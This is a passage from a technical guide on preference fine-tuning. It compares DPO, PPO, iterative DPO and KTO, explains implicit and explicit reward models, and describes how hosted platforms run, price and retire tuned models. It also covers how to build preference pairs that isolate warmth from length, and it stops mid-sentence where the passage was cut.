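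The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Training the same model with DPO on each of 14 datasets produced average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from improving the pairs than from replacing DPO with PPO.

As with InstructGPT, these models had no earlier preference training, so the size of PPO's lead may not carry over to a finished assistant.

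### Why might fresh answers help?

PPO is an online method, meaning it trains on answers the current model has just written. DPO is normally offline and trains on a fixed dataset. Iterative DPO is a hybrid in which, each round, the model writes new answers, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

It is puzzling that online training helps when the reward model has learned from the same preference pairs, because its labels for new answers can't add any information about people's preferences.

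One explanation is coverage, because DPO's loss does not directly constrain answers that are missing from the file. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, in which the file records only that the first beats the second. The loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has no probability, even if the model gives the third answer 90% of the time. The reference model in this example never gives the third answer, which breaks a condition of Theorem 1. But in their small simulation, the reference model gave an unrated answer 11% of the time, and DPO raised this to 23%. PPO is less exposed to the problem because it samples such answers during training and penalises the drift towards them.

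Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem that generalises this. To be sure of reaching the ideal model, offline methods need data that covers the answers of every model that training might produce, while online methods need data that covers only the ideal model's answers.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues report experiments at Google DeepMind in which online methods clearly outperformed offline ones. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Offline training also made models better at telling which of two answers people prefer, but worse at writing answers, while online training had the opposite effect. This is a reason for anyone running a DPO job to read the tuned model's answers as well as check its accuracy on held-out pairs.

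In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason: judging an answer is often easier than writing one. For instance, checking that a reply follows a refund policy is easier than composing one that does. A reward model only has to learn the easier task, and reinforcement learning can then search for answers that the model scores highly. DPO has to learn both tasks at once.

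Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* to separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of the scorer. They trained a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement, and used it to label pairs and judge the results. They then used several methods to train a small model with 2.8 billion weights on the same initial pairs. Each win rate below is the average of the small model's win rates against the starting model's answers and against the dataset's preferred answers.

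| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed file | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO, scored by the model's own implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO, scored by a separate reward model | 72.7% |

Fresh answers added 3.5 points, and replacing the implicit scorer with a separate one added another 5.9. So in this experiment, most of the gain came from the better scorer. However, the judge was also a separate reward model, which may have biased the result towards a scorer that worked in the same way.

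As a compromise, the researchers also trained a separate reward model, used it to estimate how strongly people would prefer the winner in each existing pair, and gave DPO these probabilities along with the original labels. This reached about 68% without generating any new answers. It took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for plain DPO and 2.67 for the iterative version.

A separate reward model can also make results worse when many of the labels are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still beat plain DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. When they reversed 45%, plain DPO fell to 37.6% and iterative DPO to 11.3%. With labels that bad, the reward model has learned very little about the gold model's preferences, and each round trains the language model on more of the reward model's mistakes.

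### Why the two kinds of reward model generalise differently

Researchers call a separate reward model "explicit" to distinguish it from the "implicit" reward model inside a DPO-tuned model. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but they make different mistakes.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They measured how often each one scored the better answer in a pair higher. Guessing would get 50%.

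| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward model was much better when the wording changed but the kind of task did not. The implicit one was better at maths and code after training on chat. After training on maths, neither did much better than guessing on chat and code. The researchers can't explain the implicit model's success on new domains, and relying on that success would be risky.

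They do offer an explanation for its trouble with wording. Suppose a model begins a reply with "Sure" 30% of the time and "Certainly" 30% of the time, and the preferred answers in the file all begin with "Sure". Training raises the probability of "Sure" to 60%. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so if the other openings shrink in proportion, "Certainly" falls to about 17%. At β = 1, training has lowered the implicit reward of "Certainly" to log(0.17/0.30), or roughly −0.56, even though it means the same thing as "Sure".

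An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, so it has no such competition between words. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of an answer that begins with "Sure" tends to raise the score of its paraphrase too.

In an extreme test of this, Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements. They marked four responses expressing agreement as preferred over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. This is far worse than guessing, as we would expect if training had made paraphrases of the preferred responses less probable.

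The researchers also analysed a simplified case in which every answer is a single token and training changes only the last layer. They proved that an implicit reward model can then fit its training data perfectly and still score exactly 50% on answers it has never seen, while an explicit one can do better if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

This account competes with the idea that implicit reward models do worse because writing answers is harder than judging them. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without being able to write them, and confirmed it on a graph puzzle. They accept that the difficulty of writing may still explain why DPO produces weaker language models than RLHF, and object only to using it to explain why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately.

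Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in the implicit form, which memorises more easily. They assigned the preference labels in a training file at random, so there was nothing to learn, and trained both kinds of reward model from the same language model with 1.4 billion weights. After three passes through the data, the explicit model's training loss was still near the level of guessing. The implicit model's training loss was close to zero, and its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs had risen.

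They attribute this to the last layer, which has about 2,000 weights in the explicit model and 103 million in the implicit one. The implicit model can also adjust its score separately at every token. The experiment covers one small model and a short training run, so it shows which form memorises more readily, but an explicit model might also memorise the labels with longer training. A DPO customer can see a training loss near zero even if the model has learned nothing useful, so pairs kept out of training are a much better check.

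### When does a separate reward model earn its cost?

A separate reward model is most clearly useful when a developer wants to choose among many answers. Ivison and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from their SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On the benchmarks that called for long answers, this raised the average by 5.8 points with a reward model of 13 billion weights and by 10.3 points with one of 70 billion. The language model didn't change, but answering each prompt took 16 times as much computation.

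Using the larger reward model in PPO instead of the smaller one raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

A separate reward model also allows training on prompts for which nobody has compared answers. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from GSM8K's own training set with a large reward model, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. Smaller reward models performed poorly on prompts unlike their own training data. A support company could similarly use thousands of old customer questions if its reward model were good enough to judge the new answers.

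The third advantage is that a separate reward model can be reused. It takes text as input, so it can score answers from any language model, which helps a developer who trains a new model every few months. Its scores may be less reliable if the new model words its answers differently. Even the explicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' tests lost about 9 points of accuracy on paraphrased and translated answers. Training a model too hard against any fixed scorer can also teach it to exploit the scorer's errors.

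Good Vibes Corp has 400 training pairs and one assistant to adjust, so it has little reason to train a separate reward model. DPO would probably provide most of the benefit, and 400 pairs may be too few to train a reliable reward model anyway.

A customer who can only send prompts and read replies can't obtain the log-probabilities that the implicit reward requires, so they can't use the learned preferences to rank 16 draft replies, label new pairs for a second round, or compare the assistant with a competitor's. They also can't check directly whether the training taught warmth or just emojis, and have to infer it from what the model writes. If the platform withdraws the model, the customer loses the learned preferences too.

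The customer still has the pairs and can use them to tune a different model or to train an explicit reward model from an open model. The original file is therefore worth keeping, along with any answers and labels left out of the training job.

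## How do hosted platforms run preference fine-tuning?

To run preference fine-tuning on a hosted platform, a customer uploads a file of preference pairs and chooses a starting model and sometimes a value for β. The platform runs the training and returns the name of a tuned model that the customer can send prompts to. The steps are similar everywhere, but platforms differ in which models they tune, what the pairs can contain and how long a tuned model lasts. OpenAI has closed its service to new customers, but in December 2026 Google, Amazon and some companies that host open models still offered preference fine-tuning.

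### The training file

The training file is in JSONL format, with each line a JSON record holding one preference pair. Each OpenAI record has three fields, shown here with the first pair from the Good Vibes Corp file.

| Field | Contents | In the gadget example |
|---|---|---|
| `input` | The prompt, including any system message | An instruction to act as a customer-support assistant, then the customer's question |
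| `preferred_output` | The better answer | The warm answer |
| `non_preferred_output` | The worse answer | The curt answer |

Microsoft uses the same field names, as do Together AI (*Preference fine-tuning*) and Fireworks AI (*Preference Optimization with DPO or ORPO*), two companies that host open models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has its own formats. Its guide for the SageMaker AI service, *DPO*, puts the two answers in fields called `chosen` and `rejected`. For Amazon's own Nova models, AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* specifies a conversation whose last turn holds two candidate answers, each with a label. A short script can convert one format to another, so moving the pairs to a different platform is fairly easy.

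The system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message, can affect what the model learns. OpenAI produced the warm answers by telling a model to be "outrageously friendly and enthusiastic", and the curt ones by telling it to show no empathy. It left both instructions out of the training file and gave every record the same neutral system message, so the model learns to be warm without being told to. If the enthusiastic instruction had stayed in the records, the model might have learned to be warm only when it saw that instruction.

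For the same reason, the tuned model should run with the system message used in training. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, it may not perform as expected with a different one.

### Submitting the job

The platform first checks the file. Microsoft requires valid JSONL with the right text encoding, a file size under 512 MB and at least 10 examples. These checks can't catch a mistake in the labels. If someone at Good Vibes Corp swapped the two answer fields, the file would still pass, and the job would train the assistant to be curt.

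Most platforms also accept a second file of validation pairs, which they use only to measure training progress. Good Vibes Corp keeps 100 pairs out of training, using 50 for validation and 50 to test the finished model.

The customer then chooses the starting model and the settings. OpenAI's example job trains GPT-4.1 mini with β at 0.1, two passes through the data and batches of 8 pairs. On 400 pairs, that comes to 50 weight updates per pass, or 100 in total. An example job from Microsoft (2026) leaves β at the platform's default and makes three passes with a batch size of 1, which would mean 1,200 updates on the same data. For a file with one label per pair, this difference in the number of updates could matter as much as the choice of β.

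Microsoft also has customers choose where the training runs. The standard tier keeps the job in the customer's region. The global tier is cheaper but may copy the data and weights to another region, which could rule it out for a company whose pairs contain real customer messages. A third tier uses idle machines at a lower price, but Microsoft can interrupt those jobs and resume them later. Training takes minutes to hours, after any wait in the queue.

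### What the customer never sees

Customers who tune a closed model such as GPT-4.1 mini never receive its weights, even after training. They also control few of the training settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* describes four: the number of passes through the training data, β, the size of the adapter (the small add-on that the job trains), and a learning rate multiplier. The multiplier scales a rate that Google has chosen, so customers can change the learning rate without knowing its actual value.

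SageMaker AI is more open. In its serverless version, where AWS manages the machines, customers can adjust 18 settings for a LoRA job, including the learning rate itself. AWS presets the rest, but publishes the full list of settings for customers who run the training on machines they choose.

Hidden settings make results hard to reproduce on another platform. A company that tunes a model on Google's platform can reuse its preference pairs and β elsewhere, but it can't repeat the training run.

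### Metrics and checkpoints

During training, Together AI reports the KL divergence from the reference model, the log-probabilities of the preferred and non-preferred answers, and preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward.

Like the loss, preference accuracy can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose that during training the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −20 to −25 and the other answer's falls from −18 to −30. The pair counts as correct, and its loss has improved, because the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 7 relative to the other's. But the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer than before training, which can only be seen by looking at the log-probabilities separately.

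Google Cloud reports only the preference loss, for the training pairs and any validation pairs. This loss would improve by the same amount whether the preferred answer had risen by 7 units or both answers had fallen as in this example, so customers would have to read the tuned model's replies to find out which had happened.

Platforms also save checkpoints, which are usable copies of the model from partway through training. Microsoft saves one after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three available to deploy. Google gives each checkpoint its own endpoint, the address an application sends prompts to, so a customer can compare how different checkpoints answer the same question. Together can stop a job automatically when the validation loss levels off.

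If the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, an earlier checkpoint may be better than the final one.

### The safety check and deployment

When a job finishes, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 safety categories. They cover hate, threatening harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence, help with illegal acts, propaganda, sensitive data, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. (Several of these topics have more than one category. Sexual content involving minors, for instance, has its own.)

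Each category has a pass threshold, which the guide doesn't give. If too many tested examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and names the category in a message added to the job. The customer can look up the results, add training data that addresses the problem and run another job. OpenAI recommends its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as a source of ideas for the extra data.

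OpenAI sets the categories and thresholds, so a publisher of erotic fiction would presumably fail however carefully it had chosen its pairs. The categories leave out ordinary business mistakes. An assistant that promised refunds the company doesn't offer could pass in all 13 categories. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

Microsoft runs safety evaluations too. If a customer pauses a job, the resulting checkpoint becomes available only after those evaluations are complete. Together's and Fireworks' guides to preference tuning don't describe any comparable safety evaluations. On Microsoft's platform, someone with the ordinary user role can run a tuning job, but only someone with the owner role can deploy the resulting model.

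After that, the customer's application sends prompts to the tuned model by name, as it would with any other model on the platform. For Nova models, the customer trains in one AWS product, SageMaker AI, and then imports the model into another, Amazon Bedrock, to run it.

### Why run SFT first?

Several platforms advise customers to run SFT on the preferred answers first, then start the DPO job from the resulting model. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends this for every job and suggests one or two passes are usually enough. Together recommends it when the data differs a lot from what the starting model learned in its original training. Microsoft gave similar advice when it launched DPO, describing the extra stage as "sometimes needed".

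DPO changes the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers, which may not help much if the model would never have written either of them. For example, a model might give each token of a 100-token reply in its own style a probability of 0.5, for a total log-probability of about −69. In a company's unusual house style, the average might be 0.1 per token, for a total of −230. At β = 0.1, DPO already assigns a 99% probability to the preferred answer being the better one once the gap has shifted by 46 in its favour. Even if all of that shift came from raising the preferred answer, its log-probability would only reach −184, or a probability of about 0.16 per token, so the model would still be very unlikely to write in the house style.

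DPO could produce the same gap by lowering the rejected answer by 46 and leaving the preferred one unchanged. SFT can lower its loss only by making the preferred answers more likely, so it is better suited to this first step.

OpenAI also argues that after SFT, the model already favours the right kind of answer, so DPO can make smaller changes to the weights, which makes training more stable and overfitting less likely. Its guide has no measurements to support this, and its own example skips SFT. Skipping it is probably fine for Good Vibes Corp, because the model being tuned, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote both answers in every pair. The warm answers can't be very far from what it would write.

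A customer who already has preference pairs doesn't need new data for the SFT stage, because they can copy the prompts and preferred answers into a second file. They do have to pay for another job. β then limits how far DPO moves the model from the SFT model, so it does nothing to undo the drift from the original model that SFT caused. A KL divergence measured from the SFT model would also leave out that drift.

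### How the platforms compare

The table shows what each platform offered in late 2026, except that Microsoft's list of models dates from May.

| Platform | Models | Data limits or advice | Conversations | Inputs | Weights trained | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family, existing customers only | Thousands of pairs suggested | Single-turn | Text | Not stated | DPO |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 family | At least 10 examples, file under 512 MB | A prompt and two replies | Text, with images listed for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | LoRA | DPO |
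| Google Cloud | Gemini models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash | Up to 10 million examples, 1 GB, and 131,072 tokens per example | A prompt and two replies | Text | Adapter | Not named, but has a β setting |
| Amazon SageMaker AI, for Nova (AWS) | Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | 1,000 pairs recommended, up to 32,768 tokens each | Multi-turn | Text, plus images for Lite and Pro | LoRA or full | DPO |
| Together AI | Open models, such as Llama 3.2 3B | On a 32K-token model, 16K tokens per side | Earlier turns allowed in the prompt | Text | LoRA optional | DPO, SimPO and other variants |
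| Fireworks AI | Open models marked as DPO-enabled | 3 to 3 million examples | Single-turn | Text | LoRA or full | DPO, ORPO |

SimPO and ORPO are alternative losses that don't use a reference model. Together AI lets customers normalise the DPO loss by answer length or add an SFT-style term for the preferred answers.

The single-turn limit matters for assistants that have long conversations. AWS's example for Nova compares two replies to "Tell me more about it", a request that makes sense only because the conversation has already mentioned Paris. Improving replies like these requires a platform that accepts earlier turns. Even then, the two candidates differ only in the final reply. No platform in the table accepts a pair of whole conversations, so a customer can't directly mark one as better than the other.

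The minimum number of pairs a platform accepts is a poor guide to how much data a job needs. Fireworks requires at least 3 pairs and Microsoft at least 10, although Microsoft warns that 10 examples won't noticeably change a model's responses.

Microsoft also did not offer preference tuning for the newest models. In May 2026, the more recent OpenAI models on its list, o4-mini and GPT-5, supported only reinforcement fine-tuning, and the open models supported only SFT. Customers with preference pairs therefore had to choose an older model or use a different method.

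### β is not portable

Platforms recommend very different values of β.

| Platform | Range | Suggested starting value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 to 2 allowed | Around 1, but 0.1 in the example job |
| Microsoft | 0.1 to 0.5 typical | The platform's default |
| Google Cloud | 0.01 to 0.5 recommended | The platform's default |
| SageMaker AI, serverless (AWS) | 0.001 to 0.1 allowed | None given |
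| SageMaker AI, Nova (AWS) | 0.001 to 0.5 allowed | 0.1 |
| Together AI | 0.05 to 0.9 advised | 0.1 |

On every platform, a lower β allows the model to change more, but the platforms disagree about which values are low. For Nova, AWS describes 0.1 as a higher value that preserves more of the original model's behaviour, while Together describes values around 0.1 as aggressive. SageMaker's serverless version has a maximum of 0.1, so customers can't enter 1, the value OpenAI suggests.

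OpenAI's own guide is inconsistent too. It recommends a β of around 1 for most practical purposes, then trains the Good Vibes Corp model at 0.1 without explaining the difference. At the lower value, the gap between the answers' log-probabilities has to change ten times as much to reach the same confidence. Following the written advice could therefore change the model much less than copying the code. Perhaps OpenAI chose the lower value because a demonstration needs an obvious change in tone.

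If two platforms use the same DPO loss, β has the same mathematical meaning on both. Its practical effect still depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the data, and platforms hide or preset some of these. Some options also change the loss itself. For example, Together's length normalisation option shrinks a gap of 5 units between two 100-token answers to 0.05, so the same β produces a margin one hundredth of the size.

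Small values of β allow large changes to the model, but Google Cloud warns that a value of 0 stops it from learning. β also multiplies every training step, so a value of 0 makes every step zero.

SageMaker's serverless version calls the DPO β `adam_beta`, which can be confusing because Adam is a common optimiser with two unrelated settings also called beta. AWS's example for Nova sets Adam's betas to 0.9 and 0.999, and the DPO β to 0.1.

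Google recommends running the first job with the default settings, which seems sensible on any platform. A customer who wants the model to change more or less can then adjust β and compare the replies. This is safer than copying a value from another platform's guide.

### What a tuned model costs

Google Cloud charges for preference tuning by the token. For each preference pair, it counts the prompt twice and adds the tokens in both answers, probably because the model has to process the prompt once with each answer. If a support prompt has 500 tokens, including its system message, and the two answers have 70 and 10, the pair counts as 1,080 tokens. The prompt accounts for 1,000 of these, which is why long system messages are expensive in preference tuning.

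On AWS, a Nova job runs on large GPU servers. It needs at least two for Nova Micro and six for Nova Pro, even when the training file is small.

Running the finished model can cost more than training it. Microsoft charges by the hour for each tuned model a customer deploys, even when no one uses it. It deletes a deployment after 15 days without a request, by which time the customer could have paid for 360 idle hours. Microsoft keeps the tuned model, so the customer can deploy it again.

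Hourly hosting is poor value for a company with several lightly used models, such as one for each brand. LoRA can help because the models can share one copy of the original weights and differ only in their small add-ons. In October 2026, Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* introduced a preview that lets several compatible add-ons share one deployment. AWS also lets customers run LoRA-tuned Nova models on demand, without reserving capacity.

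### How long it lasts

A tuned closed model depends on a base model that the customer doesn't control. When OpenAI retires a base model, it also shuts down every tuned version. According to OpenAI, tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano stopped working on 23 October 2026, and those of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini will stop on 14 January 2027.

Microsoft sells some of the same models but keeps their tuned versions available for longer. The table compares the dates for GPT-4.1 mini, using Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026.

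| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to new tuning customers | 7 May 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Last new jobs for existing customers | 6 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 or later |
| Tuned models stop working | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

If Good Vibes Corp ran its job at OpenAI on the last possible day, it could use the resulting model for about eight days. At Microsoft, it could use the model until October, a year after GPT-4.1 mini's own retirement date.

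Microsoft has changed its retirement dates before. In February 2026, it planned to stop running tuned GPT-4o models on 31 March 2027, but by June it had postponed this to 1 October. Unless it has changed the schedule again, new customers can no longer tune any of the models that Microsoft listed for DPO in May, because the base versions were all due to retire in October 2026 and only existing customers can continue training after that.

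OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1 mini, but it won't have Good Vibes Corp's tuning. Good Vibes Corp could write a prompt for the new model, or use its preference pairs to fine-tune a model on another platform.

### Why is OpenAI closing its service?

OpenAI is closing the service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until January. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation tools for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so customers can no longer rely on the part of its DPO guide that uses them to measure whether the assistant has become friendlier.

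*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes OpenAI's emailed explanation to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

The Good Vibes Corp example gives this explanation some support. GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the preferred answers from a single instruction to be friendly and enthusiastic, so the company could have put that instruction in its system message and skipped the training. It is less clear that prompting could replace training when a company can recognise the answers it wants but can't describe them.

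Falling demand may not fully explain why OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. When Microsoft announced that it would keep tuning GPT-4o, it reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of that model and GPT-4o mini. But Microsoft was advertising its own service, and hundreds of customers may be too few for OpenAI to want to keep such a service running. One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that the real problem was a shortage of GPUs, but offered no evidence.

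### Who still offers preference tuning?

In December 2026, a new customer's main options on these platforms are Gemini models at Google, Nova models at Amazon, and open models at Together or Fireworks. Sawers reports that companies can also fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but this refers to fine-tuning in general, which may not include training on preference pairs.

Open models can stay available longer than closed ones because their original weights are public. If one host drops a model, the customer can look for another host or train the model on its own machines, using the same starting weights, preference pairs and settings.

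Some platforms are also moving away from ready-made jobs. In November 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a public preview of Programmed Training, in which customers write the training loop and Microsoft runs the GPUs. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar service for SFT and reinforcement learning on open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Writing the loop gives customers far more control over training than a ready-made job does, but they need staff who know how to do it.

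This fits Laurie Voss's explanation of OpenAI's decision. Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, argued that a small group of companies with specialist teams were training models more than ever, while everyone else had turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model, Sawers reports. A ready-made DPO job mostly serves customers between these groups, who want to change a model's behaviour without writing training code.

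## What comparison data does it need?

Preference fine-tuning needs pairs of answers that differ in the quality the customer wants and in little else. DPO trains on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, so any other difference that consistently separates the two will change the model too. These unintended differences depend mostly on where the pairs come from.

### Where pairs come from

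| Source | What a label records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | Which answer a paid reader preferred | Raters aren't the customers, and may reward a confident answer whose facts they can't check |
| A/B tests | Which version of an assistant did better with randomly assigned customers | The better version can still give the worse answer to a particular question |
| User edits | How someone changed a draft before sending it | The editor may have added facts the model couldn't know, which would teach it to make them up |
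| Thumbs up or down | Whether a customer who bothered to respond was satisfied | The customer may be rating the refund policy rather than the answer |
| A stronger model as judge | Which answer the judge scored higher | The judge has biases of its own |
| Two contrasting prompts | Which instruction produced the answer | The instructions may change more than the intended quality |
| Two models of different sizes | Which model wrote the answer | The smaller model sometimes writes the better answer |

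Pairs made with contrasting prompts or different-sized models are very cheap because nobody compares the answers. Judging costs more: using GPT-4o to score answers to 271,000 prompts for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), cost about $10,000, according to Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They also cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, warn that an answer's length, its formatting and the judge's similarity to the model that wrote it can all sway the judge.

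### Turning single ratings into pairs

Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* lists thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, pairwise choices and scores as sources of preferences, but the training file accepts only pairs of answers, with the preferred one marked 1 and the rejected one marked 0. To make a pair from ratings, a company needs two answers to the same prompt with different ratings. It can't match a thumbs-up on a delivery question with a thumbs-down on a warranty question. Most customers see only one answer, so the company will often have to generate a second one and ask someone to compare them.

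The conversion also loses information, because ratings of 5 and 4, 5 and 1, or 2 and 1 all become 1 and 0. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model should arguably imitate both answers if both are good and avoid both if both are bad, but a pair doesn't distinguish these cases. The paper's RDPO method subtracts from the DPO margin an amount proportional to the rating gap, so the model needs a larger margin between a 5 and a 1 than between a 5 and a 4 to reach the same loss. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, RDPO had the highest average win rate of the methods compared. The hosted file formats have no field for a rating gap, but a customer could leave out pairs with nearly equal ratings.

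KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, avoids pairs altogether. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and named it after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO compares each answer's implicit reward with a reference point z, which is β times an estimate of the model's average KL drift. Leaving out optional weights, the loss for one answer is:

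- 1 − σ(implicit reward − z) if the answer was rated good
- 1 − σ(z − implicit reward) if it was rated bad

Suppose β is 0.1, an answer's log-probability has risen by 5, and the estimated drift is 2. The implicit reward is 0.5 and z is 0.2, so the loss is 0.43 if the customer liked the answer and 0.57 if they didn't. Training raises the implicit reward of liked answers relative to z and lowers that of disliked ones. The weights on the two kinds of loss can compensate for having far more ratings of one kind.

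KTO uses ratings of single replies, which don't show whether a better answer was possible, so a customer's thumbs-down for a correctly refused refund counts against a good reply. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that DPO consistently beat KTO in preliminary tests on reasoning data. But they had paired data, so the result offers little guidance to a company that has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

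### Separating tone from length

In the Good Vibes Corp example, the warm answer about the gadget has 48 words and the curt one has 7. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in all 400 training pairs. A model could then fit every label by learning to be warm, to write more, or to do some of both. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

Curci and colleagues give a formula for how well a single trait predicts the label when the two answers are written independently:

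accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of preferred answers with the trait − share of rejected answers with it|

If all the preferred answers are long and none of the rejected ones are, length predicts the label 100% of the time. If 90% of the preferred answers and 10% of the rejected ones contain emojis, emojis predict it 90% of the time. A trait that is equally common in both groups predicts it 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

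Even a small difference between the preferred and rejected answers can have a large effect if it is consistent. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion weights to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading answers instead reduced the average to 4.4, because SFT trains the model to imitate those answers, whereas DPO pushes it in the direction of the difference between the two. When both answers had three headings, DPO left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1.

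This suggests how to rebuild the Good Vibes Corp file. The company needs short warm answers and long curt ones as well.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Happy to check! What's your order number?" | The original warm answer |
| Curt | "Provide your order number for delivery status." | "Delivery times vary by carrier and address. Orders placed last week may have shipped. To check the status, provide the order number or the email address used at checkout. The order number is in the confirmation email. Without one of these, no delivery date is available." |

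The company can then divide its 400 pairs equally among the four combinations, with the warm answer always preferred.

| Preferred | Rejected | Pairs | Does the longer answer win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short warm | Short curt | 100 | Same length |
| Long warm | Long curt | 100 | Same length |
| Long warm | Short curt | 100 | Yes |
| Short warm | Long curt | 100 | No |

Warmth still predicts every label, but length now predicts only half of them. The company should treat emojis the same way unless it wants them in its brand voice. It should also remove unfinished answers. OpenAI's script limits every answer to 80 tokens, so some warm answers may stop mid-sentence and still be marked as preferred.

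Sometimes the better answer depends on the prompt. For example, a short reply is right if a customer asks for just the return address. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built pairs to cover such cases from answers that narrowly failed to meet their prompts, such as one with three bullet points when the prompt asked for two. They marked each answer as rejected under its original prompt, then wrote a new prompt that it satisfied and marked it as preferred there. Adding 282 of these reversed pairs to 1,443 ordinary ones raised ranking accuracy on held-out reversed prompts from 6.8% to 62.3%, without spoiling the rankings under the original prompts.

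### Which answer matters more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the preferred answer matters more than that of the rejected one. They started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-weight SFT model and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt by quality. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

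| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the preferred answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, compared with only 0.8 to 1.4 points for widening the gap while keeping the preferred answers the same.

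Geng and colleagues used the same starting model and reached a different conclusion. Their delta learning hypothesis is that training on pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model if one answer in each pair is better than the other in some useful way. They took preferred answers from a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and rejected ones from a version with 0.5 billion. These models averaged 45.8 and 34.3 on 11 benchmarks, but DPO on their answers raised the starting model from 57.2 to 59.3. Taking preferred answers from the 3-billion version and rejected ones from the 1.5-billion version raised it to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's scores.

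Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred answers came from a model about as good as the one being trained, improving them further added little.

A theorem from Pan and colleagues helps explain why weak answers can work. If the two answers are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is:

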